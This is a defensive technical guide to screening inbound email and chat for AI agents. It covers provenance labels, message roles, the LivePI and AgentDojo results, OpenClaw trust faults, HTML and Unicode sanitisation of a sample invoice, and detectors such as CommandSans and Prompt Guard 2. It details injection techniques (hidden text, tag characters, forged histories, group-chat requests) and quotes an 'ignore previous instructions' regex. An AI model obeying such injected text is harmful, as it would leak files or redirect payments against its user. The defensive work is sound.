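The results of these checks go into the provenance label. It should record delivery and authorship separately, as in this example for the supplier's email:

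```
channel:        email
delivery:       DMARC pass, supplier.example
sender:         known correspondent
author:         outside the organisation
may_instruct:   no
```

Code sets every field using the mail server's result and the company's address book, and copies nothing from the message's description of itself. Anthropic's Claude Code does this on a small scale by tagging each outside event with a source taken from the configured name of the program that delivered it.

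The label has to stay with the content through every queue and database, up to the check on tool calls. If the agent writes a summary or a note to its memory, the new text should take the lowest trust level of anything that went into it. Otherwise the agent could copy a request from the supplier's email into its notes and treat it the next day as its own plan.

Labels also have to be stored where outsiders can't edit them. Eight of the 17 plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study, used by about 8,000 websites, sent the conversation history from the visitor's browser with each request and accepted it unchecked, so a visitor could add messages that appeared to come from the developer. On 300 live sites, chatbots revealed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in 1% of cases when asked directly and in 56% when a forged system message told them to. The developer of the most popular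 plugin has since fixed the flaw.

A forged history can do more damage when the agent has tools. *Trusted Message History*, part of the documentation for the Strands Agents toolkit, warns that the toolkit's Python version trusts any history it is given. If the last message in the history is a tool call, the agent runs that tool without calling the model. A program that builds the history from the body of a web request therefore lets the caller choose the tool and its arguments. The documentation advises developers to build histories only from data their own application produced.

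### The role the model sees

The model receives much of the label only as a message role. Model providers' interfaces typically mark each piece of text as coming from the system (the developer), the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. Providers train models to give system messages the most authority, then user messages, and to treat tool output as information. If a chain passes a stranger's text to the model in the user role, the text gets the authority of the person the agent works for.

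Kaya and colleagues measured the effect of message role by inserting the same retrieved text under different roles in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. With a permissive system prompt, the five OpenAI models followed the injected instructions in 19 of 50 trials when the text was in a system message, 14 of 50 in a user message and 4 of 50 in a tool message. Seven of the 17 plugins put scraped content in the system role. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because individual results varied a lot. GPT-4o, for example, followed none of ten injections in the user role under the permissive prompt and nine of ten under a stricter one. The tool role wasn't a complete defence, since Gemini 2.5 Pro followed half of the injections there.

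In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise which role a piece of text was in. They placed the same passages of ordinary web text in every role, so the probes could learn only the effect of the role tags. When the researchers marked real user messages as tool output, the probes in four models still gave the messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and at most 20% of being tool output. The models seemed to judge the source mainly by how the text sounded.

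They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, using the same command each time but varying the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model registered the command least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it did so most strongly. Even stating that the text came from the user could make the model register it more strongly as user text. The probed models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish roles better. Setting the correct role is still worthwhile, as the plugin results show, and takes almost no effort. But tool-call authorisation should use the provenance label directly, because the model may be wrong about who is speaking.

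### LivePI: the same goals through different channels

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested how much the channel matters in a running agent. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual server and gave it a shell, a browser, a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, and working email and chat accounts that they controlled. The benchmark, last updated in May 2026, has 169 cases. Each combines a surface (the channel the attack comes through), one of 12 techniques for presenting it and one of five goals, which were:

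- emailing wallet files to an outsider
- switching off the firewall and automatic updates
- downloading and running a script
- forwarding a summary of the inbox
- transferring cryptocurrency

The seven surfaces were group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, email, a local document, links to code repositories, and a GitHub Gist (a public page for sharing text or code). A case counted as a success only if the injected content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A GPT-5.3 model judged this, and the researchers also checked evidence such as sent mail, transactions and firewall settings. These are the success rates without any added defence:

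| Surface | Cases per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repository links | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Gist | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

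Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 15 attacks sent through group chats, but on only 3 of the 154 sent through other surfaces. To explain the difference, Zhao and colleagues examined OpenClaw's code. It added messages from any group member to the context in the user role, the same as the owner's messages, while emails, files and web pages entered as tool results. The group attack also worked from an account that had never paired with OpenClaw. Pairing was required to message the agent privately, but the default group policy let any member address it.

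The group-chat sample is small, with only 15 cases per model: five goals on three services, each with one wording and no repeated runs. Even if the cases were independent, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate of about 80%. Luck is an unlikely explanation because all five models gave the same result, but the cause is uncertain because the attacks differed in more than role. The group attacks were direct requests to the agent, whereas the email attacks used ten other techniques, and no run delivered the same sentence in both roles. Zhao and colleagues call the role difference one principal cause, which seems right given the plugin experiments. Another fair reading is that the agent was configured to take requests from everyone in the group and did so. Under either reading, the remedy is to give the user role only to senders on the allowlist and to pass on other members'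 messages, if the agent needs them, as labelled background.

The role doesn't explain the differences among the other surfaces. Emails, local documents and Gists all entered as tool results, yet GLM-5 failed on half of the document attacks and none of the Gist attacks. In the document cases, the user asked the agent to complete a to-do list in order, which could lead the agent to follow whatever the list contained. But in the Gist cases, the user asked it to follow a tutorial's steps, and four of the five models ignored every injection. The email rates of 2% to 20% may also understate how often a determined attacker would succeed, because the researchers chose the ten techniques in advance and didn't revise them against each model.

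The repository attacks are different again, because the harmful code runs when the agent installs or imports the package. The model doesn't have to follow any instruction in the text, so a chain that screens only text has nothing to find. (Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence, which a later section covers.)

### When the chain raises trust by mistake

In April 2026, OpenClaw fixed several faults in which its own code gave outside content too much trust. GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one in the web address that outside services call to wake the agent. The code authenticated callers correctly but then added their payloads to the prompt as trusted system text, treating proof of who delivered a payload as a reason to trust its contents. A signed GitHub webhook with a malicious issue title would cause the same problem in any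 chain that made this mistake.

GitLab's *GHSA-7g8c-cfr3-vqqr* (2026) covers a second fault, in which external input to agent hooks could enter the queue as trusted system events. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-43534* (2026), attackers could supply malicious hook names. A sanitizer that cleaned only the message body would have missed these names, which are metadata. According to GCVE's *GHSA-7G8C-CFR3-VQQR* (2026), OpenClaw's fix cleans the names and marks the events as untrusted before queuing them. GitLab scores the fault 7.5 out of 10 and OSV scores it 9.3, but they use different versions of the standard severity scale.

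In the third case, output from a scheduled agent run triggered by a webhook could reach the main session without its `trusted: false` marker, and OpenClaw then presented it as a trusted system event. GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) rates this as low severity because it didn't directly bypass authentication, tool policy or the sandbox. The underlying problem is that OpenClaw trusted unlabeled events by default. If it had trusted only events marked `trusted: true`, the same oversight would have caused the output to be treated as untrusted.

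A correct label also has no effect if the code that should act on it doesn't read it. OpenClaw has a check that removes the owner's privileges from any background run that involves untrusted content. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, before a fix in version 2026.4.14, that check could skip wake events from webhooks, so the run kept an owner-like context. Developers can test for this by sending a harmless message through every entry point, including scheduled jobs and retries, and confirming that when the agent proposes a tool call, the message is still labeled untrusted and the agent's privileges have dropped.

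## How is a message cleaned without losing what it says?

Sender checks don't change the text of a message, so the next stage is the sanitizer. HTML email can hide text in many places where a model would read it but a person wouldn't see it. Infosecurity Magazine lists four techniques that Barracuda often found in its October 2026 research on phishing mail aimed at AI assistants: HTML comments, text made invisible with CSS (the styling language of web pages and HTML email), Base64-encoded data and zero-width characters. In one of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the summarising assistant to add a false priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. Estado de Minas' *VGrid orienta segurança de IA conectada ao e-mail* (2026) reports that later that month Sublime Security described a similar campaign, in which hidden instructions were meant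 to make AI agents forward a bill to accounts payable.

### One invoice, from raw email to clean text

This is a shortened invoice email as it might arrive. Placeholders stand for four injections and for a long passage of terms.

```
Content-Type: multipart/alternative; boundary="b1"

--b1
Content-Type: text/plain; charset="utf-8"

[injection 1]

--b1
Content-Type: text/html; charset="utf-8"
Content-Transfer-Encoding: quoted-printable

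<!-- [injection 2] -->
<p>Invoice 2071: 40 chairs, =EF=BC=93,200 euros</p>
<p style=3D"font-size:0">[injection 3]</p>
<p>Pay=E2=80=8Bment due 30 October</p>
<p>&lt;/email&gt; [injection 4]</p>
<p>[20 pages of terms]</p>

--b1--
```

The email contains two versions of the message, and most mail programs show the HTML one. A developer might prefer the plain-text version because it needs less cleaning, but the recipient normally never sees it, so an attacker can put anything there. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* describes a campaign that did this. The human reader saw a warning about an expiring password, and the plain-text section contained a prompt injection. The chain should therefore choose the version that the recipient's mail program would display, which removes injection 1:

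```
<!-- [injection 2] -->
<p>Invoice 2071: 40 chairs, =EF=BC=93,200 euros</p>
<p style=3D"font-size:0">[injection 3]</p>
<p>Pay=E2=80=8Bment due 30 October</p>
<p>&lt;/email&gt; [injection 4]</p>
<p>[20 pages of terms]</p>
```

This loses nothing when both versions say the same thing. But many invoices arrive as PDFs attached to emails that say little more than "see attached", and those PDFs need a separate cleaning process.

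The chain then reverses the encoding named in the header. Quoted-printable writes unusual bytes as an equals sign followed by two hexadecimal digits. In the decoded text, `⟨ZWSP⟩` stands for a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen:

```
<!-- [injection 2] -->
<p>Invoice 2071: 40 chairs, ３,200 euros</p>
<p style="font-size:0">[injection 3]</p>
<p>Pay⟨ZWSP⟩ment due 30 October</p>
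<p>&lt;/email&gt; [injection 4]</p>
<p>[20 pages of terms]</p>
```

Base64, which writes any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, needs more care. When the header declares it, the chain should decode it, as it does quoted-printable. An undeclared Base64 string in the body looks like gibberish to a person, but many models can read it. If the chain decoded that string and put the result back in the message, any attack hidden in it would reach the agent in plain words. It is safer to replace long undeclared strings with a note and give the decoded text only to the detector. The agent then loses legitimate encoded data, such as a security certificate that a customer has pasted into a support request.

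#### Keeping only visible text

Some summarisers follow instructions hidden in a message. In a test described by ReversingLabs, researchers hid instructions in an email as white text of zero size. The instructions told the summarisation service to ignore the visible message and summarise the hidden text instead.

Removing text with a font size of zero would remove injection 3, but it would miss many other ways of hiding text. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes retail-themed phishing emails that also cropped the visible area to nothing or moved text about 10,000 pixels off the screen. The emails combined several methods so that the text stayed hidden if a security tool undid one. The hidden text was harmless filler, which made the message look more innocent to spam filters. An email in Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*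 hid its text with transparency, colour, size limits and a property meant for Outlook.

Instead of relying on a growing list of rules, middleware can render the message and keep only what appears. Microsoft's email security product, Defender for Office 365, can do this by taking a picture of the message and extracting the visible text with optical character recognition (Microsoft, 2026). This takes more computing time, and a misread digit in an account number would be a serious error. For an invoice, it would be sensible to use the picture to decide which passages are visible and then copy their characters from the HTML.

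After this step the example is:

```
<!-- [injection 2] -->
<p>Invoice 2071: 40 chairs, ３,200 euros</p>
<p>Pay⟨ZWSP⟩ment due 30 October</p>
<p>&lt;/email&gt; [injection 4]</p>
<p>[20 pages of terms]</p>
```

Honest senders hide text too. Newsletters often contain a preview line that appears only in the inbox list, and some messages have labels for screen readers or a second layout for phones. A rule that removes white text would also delete a white heading on a dark blue banner.

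#### Comments and tags

An HTML parser can now drop the comments and convert the rest to text:

```
Invoice 2071: 40 chairs, ３,200 euros
Pay⟨ZWSP⟩ment due 30 October
</email> [injection 4]
[20 pages of terms]
```

Legitimate HTML comments mostly contain layout code for older versions of Outlook, which an agent seldom needs. The middleware should remove comments with a parser, because a simple search for comment markers would also delete examples from an email about HTML. The parser should decode entities such as `&lt;` only once, because decoding twice would change text where somebody deliberately wrote out an entity.

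Markdown, a simple text format for headings, lists and tables, keeps most of a message's visible structure, so it is a better choice than plain text for messages with tables or lists. An invoice with ten items is hard to read without its columns, and in Khodayari and colleagues' trials, models followed injections more often when they received a page as plain text.

#### Invisible characters and NFKC

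The zero-width space in "Payment" splits the word so that a filter searching for "payment" won't find it. In 2026, Microsoft found the same trick used on a large scale with tag characters, which are invisible copies of ordinary keyboard characters. Unicode once intended them for labelling languages. Researchers had shown that tag characters can spell out whole instructions that only a model reads, so Microsoft wrote a rule to search mail for them. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. In the sample Microsoft examined, senders had put the characters inside words such as "funding" to get business-loan phishing past filters, and the characters contained no instructions. Removing the characters works against both hidden instructions and split words.

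But removing every invisible character damages ordinary text. Microsoft's first version of the rule kept matching harmless messages because the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. The zero-width joiner combines emojis into one, so without it a family emoji becomes a row of separate people. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside ordinary words, and some Indian scripts need both characters to display certain letters correctly.

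After removing the invisible characters, the chain applies Normalization Form Compatibility Composition (NFKC), one of Unicode's standard normalisation forms. NFKC first replaces variants of a character with the ordinary version, then combines letters and accents into single characters where Unicode has them. In the example, it turns the wide `３`, used in East Asian typesetting, into a normal 3.

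NFKC can also change the meaning of a number. It turns "10²" into "102", and "2½ hours" into "21⁄2 hours", which a model could read as twenty-one halves. A chain that handles invoices could apply NFKC only to the detector's copy and give the agent a copy in NFC, a milder form that combines accents but leaves fractions and superscripts alone. Neither form converts lookalike letters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а".

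#### Length and delimiters

One of the two remaining steps limits the message's length, so that a sender can't fill the context or run up processing costs. The other neutralizes the `</email>` in the fourth injection. If the framing stage wraps each message between `<email>` and `</email>`, the sender's copy of the closing marker makes the text after it look as if it came from outside the email. The chain can prevent this by writing the angle brackets as `&lt;` and `&gt;`.

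This Python function carries out the last four steps:

```python
import re, unicodedata

def tags(letters):
    return "".join(chr(0xE0000 + ord(c)) for c in letters)

FLAGS = "|".join("\U0001F3F4" + tags(code) + "\U000E007F"
                 for code in ("gbeng", "gbsct", "gbwls"))
HIDDEN = "[\U000E0000-\U000E007F\u200B\u2060\uFEFF\u00AD]"
PATTERN = re.compile(f"({FLAGS})|{HIDDEN}")

def clean_text(text, limit):
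    text = PATTERN.sub(lambda m: m.group(1) or "", text)
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", text)
    if len(text) > limit:
        text = text[:limit] + "\n[rest of message removed]"
    return (text.replace("&", "&amp;")
                .replace("<", "&lt;").replace(">", "&gt;"))
```

The pattern keeps the three flags and deletes all other tag characters, along with four other invisible ones. It leaves both joiners in place, so an attacker could still use them to split English words. A stricter version could delete a joiner when the characters on both sides are Latin letters. The function escapes the brackets after NFKC because NFKC can itself produce them from wide variants. (A later section covers other failures that come from cleaning at the wrong moment.)

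The content changes as follows, first when the function removes the invisible character:

```
Invoice 2071: 40 chairs, ３,200 euros
Payment due 30 October
</email> [injection 4]
[20 pages of terms]
```

then after NFKC:

```
Invoice 2071: 40 chairs, 3,200 euros
Payment due 30 October
</email> [injection 4]
[20 pages of terms]
```

after the length limit:

```
Invoice 2071: 40 chairs, 3,200 euros
Payment due 30 October
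</email> [injection 4]
[first page of terms]
[rest of message removed]
```

and finally after escaping, which gives the text that the agent reads:

```
Invoice 2071: 40 chairs, 3,200 euros
Payment due 30 October
&lt;/email&gt; [injection 4]
[first page of terms]
[rest of message removed]
```

The length limit can remove something important, such as a late-payment charge on page 12 of the terms, so the agent should tell the user that it read only part of the message. Escaping makes code and formulas harder to read, although models generally understand `&lt;`. A developer who wants to leave code untouched can instead give each message's markers a new random number that the sender can't guess. Model providers also use special markers to separate the turns of a conversation. The developer should set the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to treat any copy of those markers in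 a message as ordinary text.

Each step should record in the metadata what it removed, so that a detector can still use that information. For example, tag characters are so rare in normal mail, apart from the three flag emoji that use them, that Microsoft treats them as a strong sign of abuse.

The fourth injection is still in the message because it is visible text. Nothing in its encoding or styling distinguishes it from the rest of the invoice, so handling it requires a method based on what the words mean or where they came from.

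### Marking outside text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks with Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposes spotlighting, a method that removes nothing from the message. It involves marking all outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. The marking can be a pair of delimiters around the text, a special character repeated throughout it (datamarking), or an encoding such as Base64 applied to the whole text. The framing stage in the minimal chain uses delimiters.

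In the original tests, spotlighting reduced attack success from more than 50% to less than 2%, according to the summary in *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025). Later tests by other researchers found much smaller effects. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) tested delimiters on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in which agents use simulated email, banking, travel and Slack tools. Against the strongest of three attacks, delimiters lowered the success rate from 26% to 23% on gpt-oss-120b, from 22% to 13% on Llama-3.1-70b and from 30% to 25% on qwen3-32b. Repeating the user's request after the outside text worked better on all three models.

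Datamarking had a larger effect in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025). It reduced attack success on three small open models from 72–86% to 32–39%. In this test it did better than repeating the user's request, the reverse of the result for delimiters. The effect therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the form of marking. Neither test covered the encoded form, which requires a model that can reliably read the encoding.

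Spotlighting is worth using because delimiters add almost no overhead and leave the message intact. In Yu and colleagues' test, they also increased the number of tasks that two of the three models completed when there was no attack. But attacks succeeded 13% to 39% of the time in later tests, so spotlighting can't be the main protection for an agent that sends mail.

### Deleting instructions meant for an AI

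CommandSans is a small language model that flags every token that is part of an instruction to an AI system, and the chain then deletes the flagged tokens. It doesn't try to decide whether an instruction is malicious. Das and colleagues reason that data from a tool shouldn't contain any instructions to the agent, so harmless ones can be removed too.

CommandSans was easier to train because it didn't need a collection of real attacks. For its training data, GPT-4 marked the instructions addressed to an AI in 4,000 samples from two public datasets used for teaching models to follow instructions and use tools. A second version, CommandSans*, also trained on 5,431 synthetic tool results with attacks inserted. Both versions have 279 million parameters and can only label tokens, whereas a general-purpose model doing the same job might follow the injection it was supposed to remove.

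These are the AgentDojo results for CommandSans*, using an attack that presents itself as an important instruction:

| Agent's model | Attack success, undefended | With CommandSans* | Tasks completed without an attack, undefended | With CommandSans* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

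The benchmark has only 97 ordinary tasks, so a difference of four or five points is four or five tasks, and the apparent improvement for GPT-4o may be due to chance. The loss is small compared with the loss from a detector that blocked whole tool results, with which GPT-4o could complete only 7% of the tasks. Das and colleagues also trained a similar tagger to find only malicious injections. With GPT-4o, it reduced attack success only to 21.9%, which supports their decision to target all instructions to an AI.

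CommandSans did less well on BIPIA, a benchmark whose injections avoid stock phrases. The first version reduced the overall attack success rate from 57.1% to 13.8%, but CommandSans*, the version with extra attack training, reduced it only to 26.5%. Neither version made much difference on questions about computer code, because the tagger removed the malicious instruction but left the malicious code that came with it. On SEP, which measures how often a model carries out instructions embedded in data, CommandSans* lowered the rate from 68.3% to 5.7%. About 82% of the cleaned texts exactly matched the versions from before the injection.

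Das and colleagues then invited experts to attack an email agent protected by the first version of CommandSans. The attackers had the source code but not the model's weights, and they could see which words CommandSans deleted and revise their attacks accordingly. Their success rate was 2.8%, compared with 34.4% without the defence. They found two methods that worked. One broke up key words with punctuation, and Das and colleagues responded by retraining the model with random characters in the text. The other rewrote the command as a compliance rule from a third party, so that it no longer read as an instruction to the assistant. Only one of 360 submissions succeeded that way, but retraining on broken-up words does not address it.

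Invoice fraud can get past the tagger in a simpler way. In one of the training examples, a letter asks its human reader to pay money into the sender's bank account and email the receipt. The labels mark only a note addressed to the reader's email assistant, not the payment request. This is the right choice for a tool that must not delete ordinary business requests, but it means CommandSans will probably keep the earlier example in which a supposed supplier asks for three invoices to go to a new accountant. The tagger can also delete too much. If a security team forwards a phishing email and asks the agent what the email says, CommandSans may remove the sentence the team is asking about. A chain can avoid this by skipping the deletion for such tasks and running the agent without tools.

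#### Other models that find and delete injections

Two other proposals from 2025 use larger models. DataFilter fine-tunes a language model to rewrite the data without the injection. The model also receives the user's request so that it can distinguish legitimate content from injected text. PromptArmor needs no training because it prompts an existing general-purpose model to detect any injection and identify the text to remove.

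Zhong and colleagues tested a method like PromptArmor's by asking GPT-3.5-Turbo to find and remove injections before five small open models read the text. Attack success rates fell from 61–86% to 8–10%. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, and a current one would probably find more injections. But the method needs an extra call to a large model for every message, and an attacker can try to manipulate that model too.

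Zhong and colleagues' own method, Rennervate, uses the attention patterns of the model it protects. Attention gives different weights to earlier tokens as a language model produces each new one. If the model has started to follow an injection, the weights on the injected words differ from those on ordinary data. Rennervate lets the model begin a response and records the attention from up to 32 response tokens back to each token of the outside text. A small classifier turns these patterns into a score for each input token. Rennervate averages the scores of neighbouring tokens to smooth out isolated errors, then deletes the tokens it has marked as injected. The model can then answer again from the cleaned text.

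In a test with 1,000 injected texts, attack success on the five models fell from between 61% and 86% to at most 0.2%. Zhong and colleagues also compared answers based on the cleaned text with answers based on the original text without an injection. The answers from cleaned text were preferred between 43.6% and 46.8% of the time, a small loss from the 50% that would mean no difference. The injections were simple questions with known answers, such as what the first month of the year is, and the classifier had trained on the same types of attack. On other datasets, detection accuracy fell to about 80% for some combinations of model and task.

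Rennervate is awkward to use in an inbound chain because it measures the model's attention, which requires the model to process the uncleaned message first. The developer must therefore prevent tool calls during that first pass. Rennervate also needs access to the model's internal values, which commercial model services generally don't provide, so it is an option for organisations that run their own open models.

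### Keeping only what the task needs

Yu and colleagues try to keep only the data the task needs. An agent that looks up a contact to send an email needs only the address, but the tool may also return a phone number, a description and a comments field, any of which could contain an injection. Before each tool call, their ParseData step prompts the model to specify what data it expects, including the format and limits. For example, an email address has a recognisable form, and an age should fall between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, a model extracts the data that fits and discards the rest.

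ParseData doesn't help when the task needs a long text, such as an email to summarise, so Yu and colleagues added CheckTool, which gives the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. The text goes through unless the model tries to make a call, in which case the chain can reject the text or have the model remove the words that led to the call. CheckTool is useful only if the code intercepts the trial call before the tool runs.

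With ParseData followed by CheckTool, the AgentDojo results against the strongest attack were:

| Agent's model | Attack success, undefended | With both steps | Tasks completed without an attack, undefended | With both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| qwen3-32b | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

None of the existing defences that Yu and colleagues tested brought attack success below 4%, but with ParseData and CheckTool together, the agent running on qwen3-32b lost almost half of its successful tasks. CheckTool caused much of that loss, because the model mistook normal data for a trigger and removed information it needed. ParseData alone is a better compromise for this model. When ParseData could also see the full conversation, qwen3-32b completed 72.2% of the tasks. Attack success averaged 0.7%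 over three attacks and a run without any, compared with 10.3% for the undefended agent.

CheckTool also misses attacks that don't need a tool. The hidden block in Barracuda's invoice example changed what the assistant told its user, and a summary with a false payment instruction can lead to a fraudulent transfer even if the agent calls no tools. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ParseData can let through false data that has the correct format. If an attacker supplies a false email address for the right person, the agent sends the payment to that address with the tool the user wanted it to use.

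#### Extraction into a fixed schema

ParseData lets the model decide during the task what to keep. For routine work such as invoices, a developer can decide in advance by writing a fixed schema, a list of fields with the values that each may contain. The agent would then receive only this from the example:

```
invoice_number:  2071          digits only
amount:          3200.00       number
currency:        EUR           from a fixed list
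due_date:        2026-10-30    date
```

A model without tools can fill in the fields, and ordinary code checks them. The fourth injection might still cause the model to extract the wrong amount, but it can't pass a sentence of instructions to the agent as long as every field has a narrow format. A free-text field such as "notes" would remove this protection.

The schema discards everything its designer didn't expect, which can include information the agent needs. If the supplier writes that half of the chairs will arrive late, that information doesn't reach the agent, which may schedule the full payment. The developer can add a yes-or-no field for delivery problems, or show the cleaned email to a person whenever the extracting model finds something that doesn't fit the schema. The schema above has no field for a bank account. The payment code should take the account number from the company's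 own supplier records, since an account number in an email can have a valid format and still belong to the attacker.

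## How do detectors decide, and what do their errors cost?

The fourth injection in the invoice survived cleaning, so the detector has to recognise it. A detector's miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. A setting that lowers one rate usually raises the other.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

Pattern rules search for known phrases or structures. In a tutorial on building a safety filter, indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor* includes this one:

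```
ignore (?:all )?(?:previous |prior )?instructions
```

A rule that matches the best-known injection phrase and several variants runs in microseconds, costs almost nothing and always gives the same verdict on the same text. It also blocks a message from an honest supplier who writes "please ignore previous instructions about the delivery address", and it misses any attack that is worded differently. Rules also go out of date. The phishing campaign that hid tag characters inside words mostly stopped using them after 15 May 2026, according to Microsoft, but the campaign continued.

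A trained classifier is a small language model that produces a score instead of text. Its developers train it on thousands of examples labelled as attacks or harmless, adjusting its weights until the attacks score higher. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that these take 92 and 19 milliseconds respectively to process 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. An organisation can run such a model on its own hardware without paying for each call. The same weights give the same score on the same input, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. Classifiers tend to miss attacks that don't resemble their training examples.

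A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a message contains an attack. It can consider the message's meaning, and the user's task if the prompt includes it. It is also slow and expensive. indepth.dev puts the delay at 200 to 800 milliseconds and estimates that judging every request roughly doubles the bill for running models. A judge may give different verdicts on the same message, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Turning off the randomness helps, but the provider of a hosted model can still change the model. Judges tend to miss requests that are suspicious only to someone who knows the business, such as a request to send invoices to a new accountant.

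A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared four prompts on 10,054 texts, some harmless and some with indirect injections. The share of injections caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. The most sensitive prompt told the judge to act as a security analyst, and with it the judge flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from the BIPIA benchmark. Anyone who edits a judge's prompt should therefore retest the judge as if it were a new detector.

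### The same detector on different data

Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate on a private set of English jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model drop its restrictions. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on 47,611 texts from four public benchmarks and found that it caught 1.2% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

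Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of attacks. Meta designed the first Prompt Guard to detect any attempt to change an agent's goal, but it produced too many false positives because it had no information about what the user wanted. Meta therefore limited the second version to explicit jailbreak techniques. About three quarters of Lan and colleagues' texts come from BIPIA, whose injections avoid stock phrases, so Prompt Guard 2 was largely tested on attacks outside its intended scope. An inbox can receive both kinds of attack, so a developer who saw only Meta's figure would expect far too much of the detector.

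Lan and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities for automatic decisions, and a judge running on GPT-5.5. These are the results when each detector flags anything that scores at least 0.5:

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 93.2% | 10.0% | 44 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 90.8% | 14.3% | 46 ms |
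| Jev | 64.9% | 4.8% | 191 ms |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 17.1% | 13.0% | 3,890 ms |

The judge performed far better than the other detectors at this setting, but one call in twenty took longer than 6.6 seconds. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 8.4% of the attacks. Nearly all the harmless texts came from a benchmark built to stress detectors, so these false positive rates don't predict those of an ordinary mailbox.

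Prompt Guard 2 did better on an agent benchmark. Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models, and the larger version reduced attack success from 17.6% to 7.5%. Task completion fell slightly, from 47.7% to 47.0%. They note that the runs contain only a narrow class of attack, in which the malicious text is presented as an important instruction.

AlignmentCheck uses a language model as a judge to compare each action the agent takes with the user's original request. In tests with Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, attack success fell to 2.9% and task completion to 43.1%. AlignmentCheck can't serve as an inbound stage because it examines the agent's behaviour after the message has arrived, but its results suggest that a detector benefits from knowing what the user asked for.

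### From a score to a verdict

A classifier or judge returns a number, and the chain's code turns it into a verdict. indepth.dev uses two thresholds for its injection classifier:

```
if score >= 0.80:    block
elif score >= 0.40:  ask the judge
else:                pass
```

The thresholds should depend on what each error costs. If a score really were the probability *p* that a message is an attack, blocking would be the cheaper choice whenever

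*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the cost of blocking a harmless message and *M* is the cost of missing an attack. Lan and colleagues use an illustrative ratio of 1 to 100, which gives a threshold of about 1%. Few people would guess so low a number, and it shows how little suspicion justifies a block when the agent can move money.

A detector's scores are seldom true probabilities. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw output by a constant before converting it to a probability. The constant is chosen using labelled examples. This makes overconfident scores less extreme but doesn't change how texts rank, so an attack that scored below a thousand harmless emails still does.

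That limits the usefulness of the middle band. The attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed had an average score of 0.011, so most would pass through indepth.dev's code without reaching the judge. Lan and colleagues calculated that for the whole system to miss no more than 1% of attacks, every classifier would have to send more than 91.8% of texts to the GPT-5.5 judge, starting with those it was least certain about. The system would then flag 41% to 46% of the harmless texts, because the researchers had set the judge's threshold very low to avoid misses.

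In other cases the threshold is the main problem. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found that Prompt Guard 2 scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text 93% of the time on the test data. But at the default threshold it caught only 13.6% of the attacks, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

A threshold doesn't carry over from one trained model to another, even when the design is the same. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a DeBERTa classifier (the type Prompt Guard 2 also uses) five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. If a developer installs a new version of a detector but keeps the old threshold, the detector may flag almost nothing or block much of the mail.

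### Whole emails, chunks and sentences

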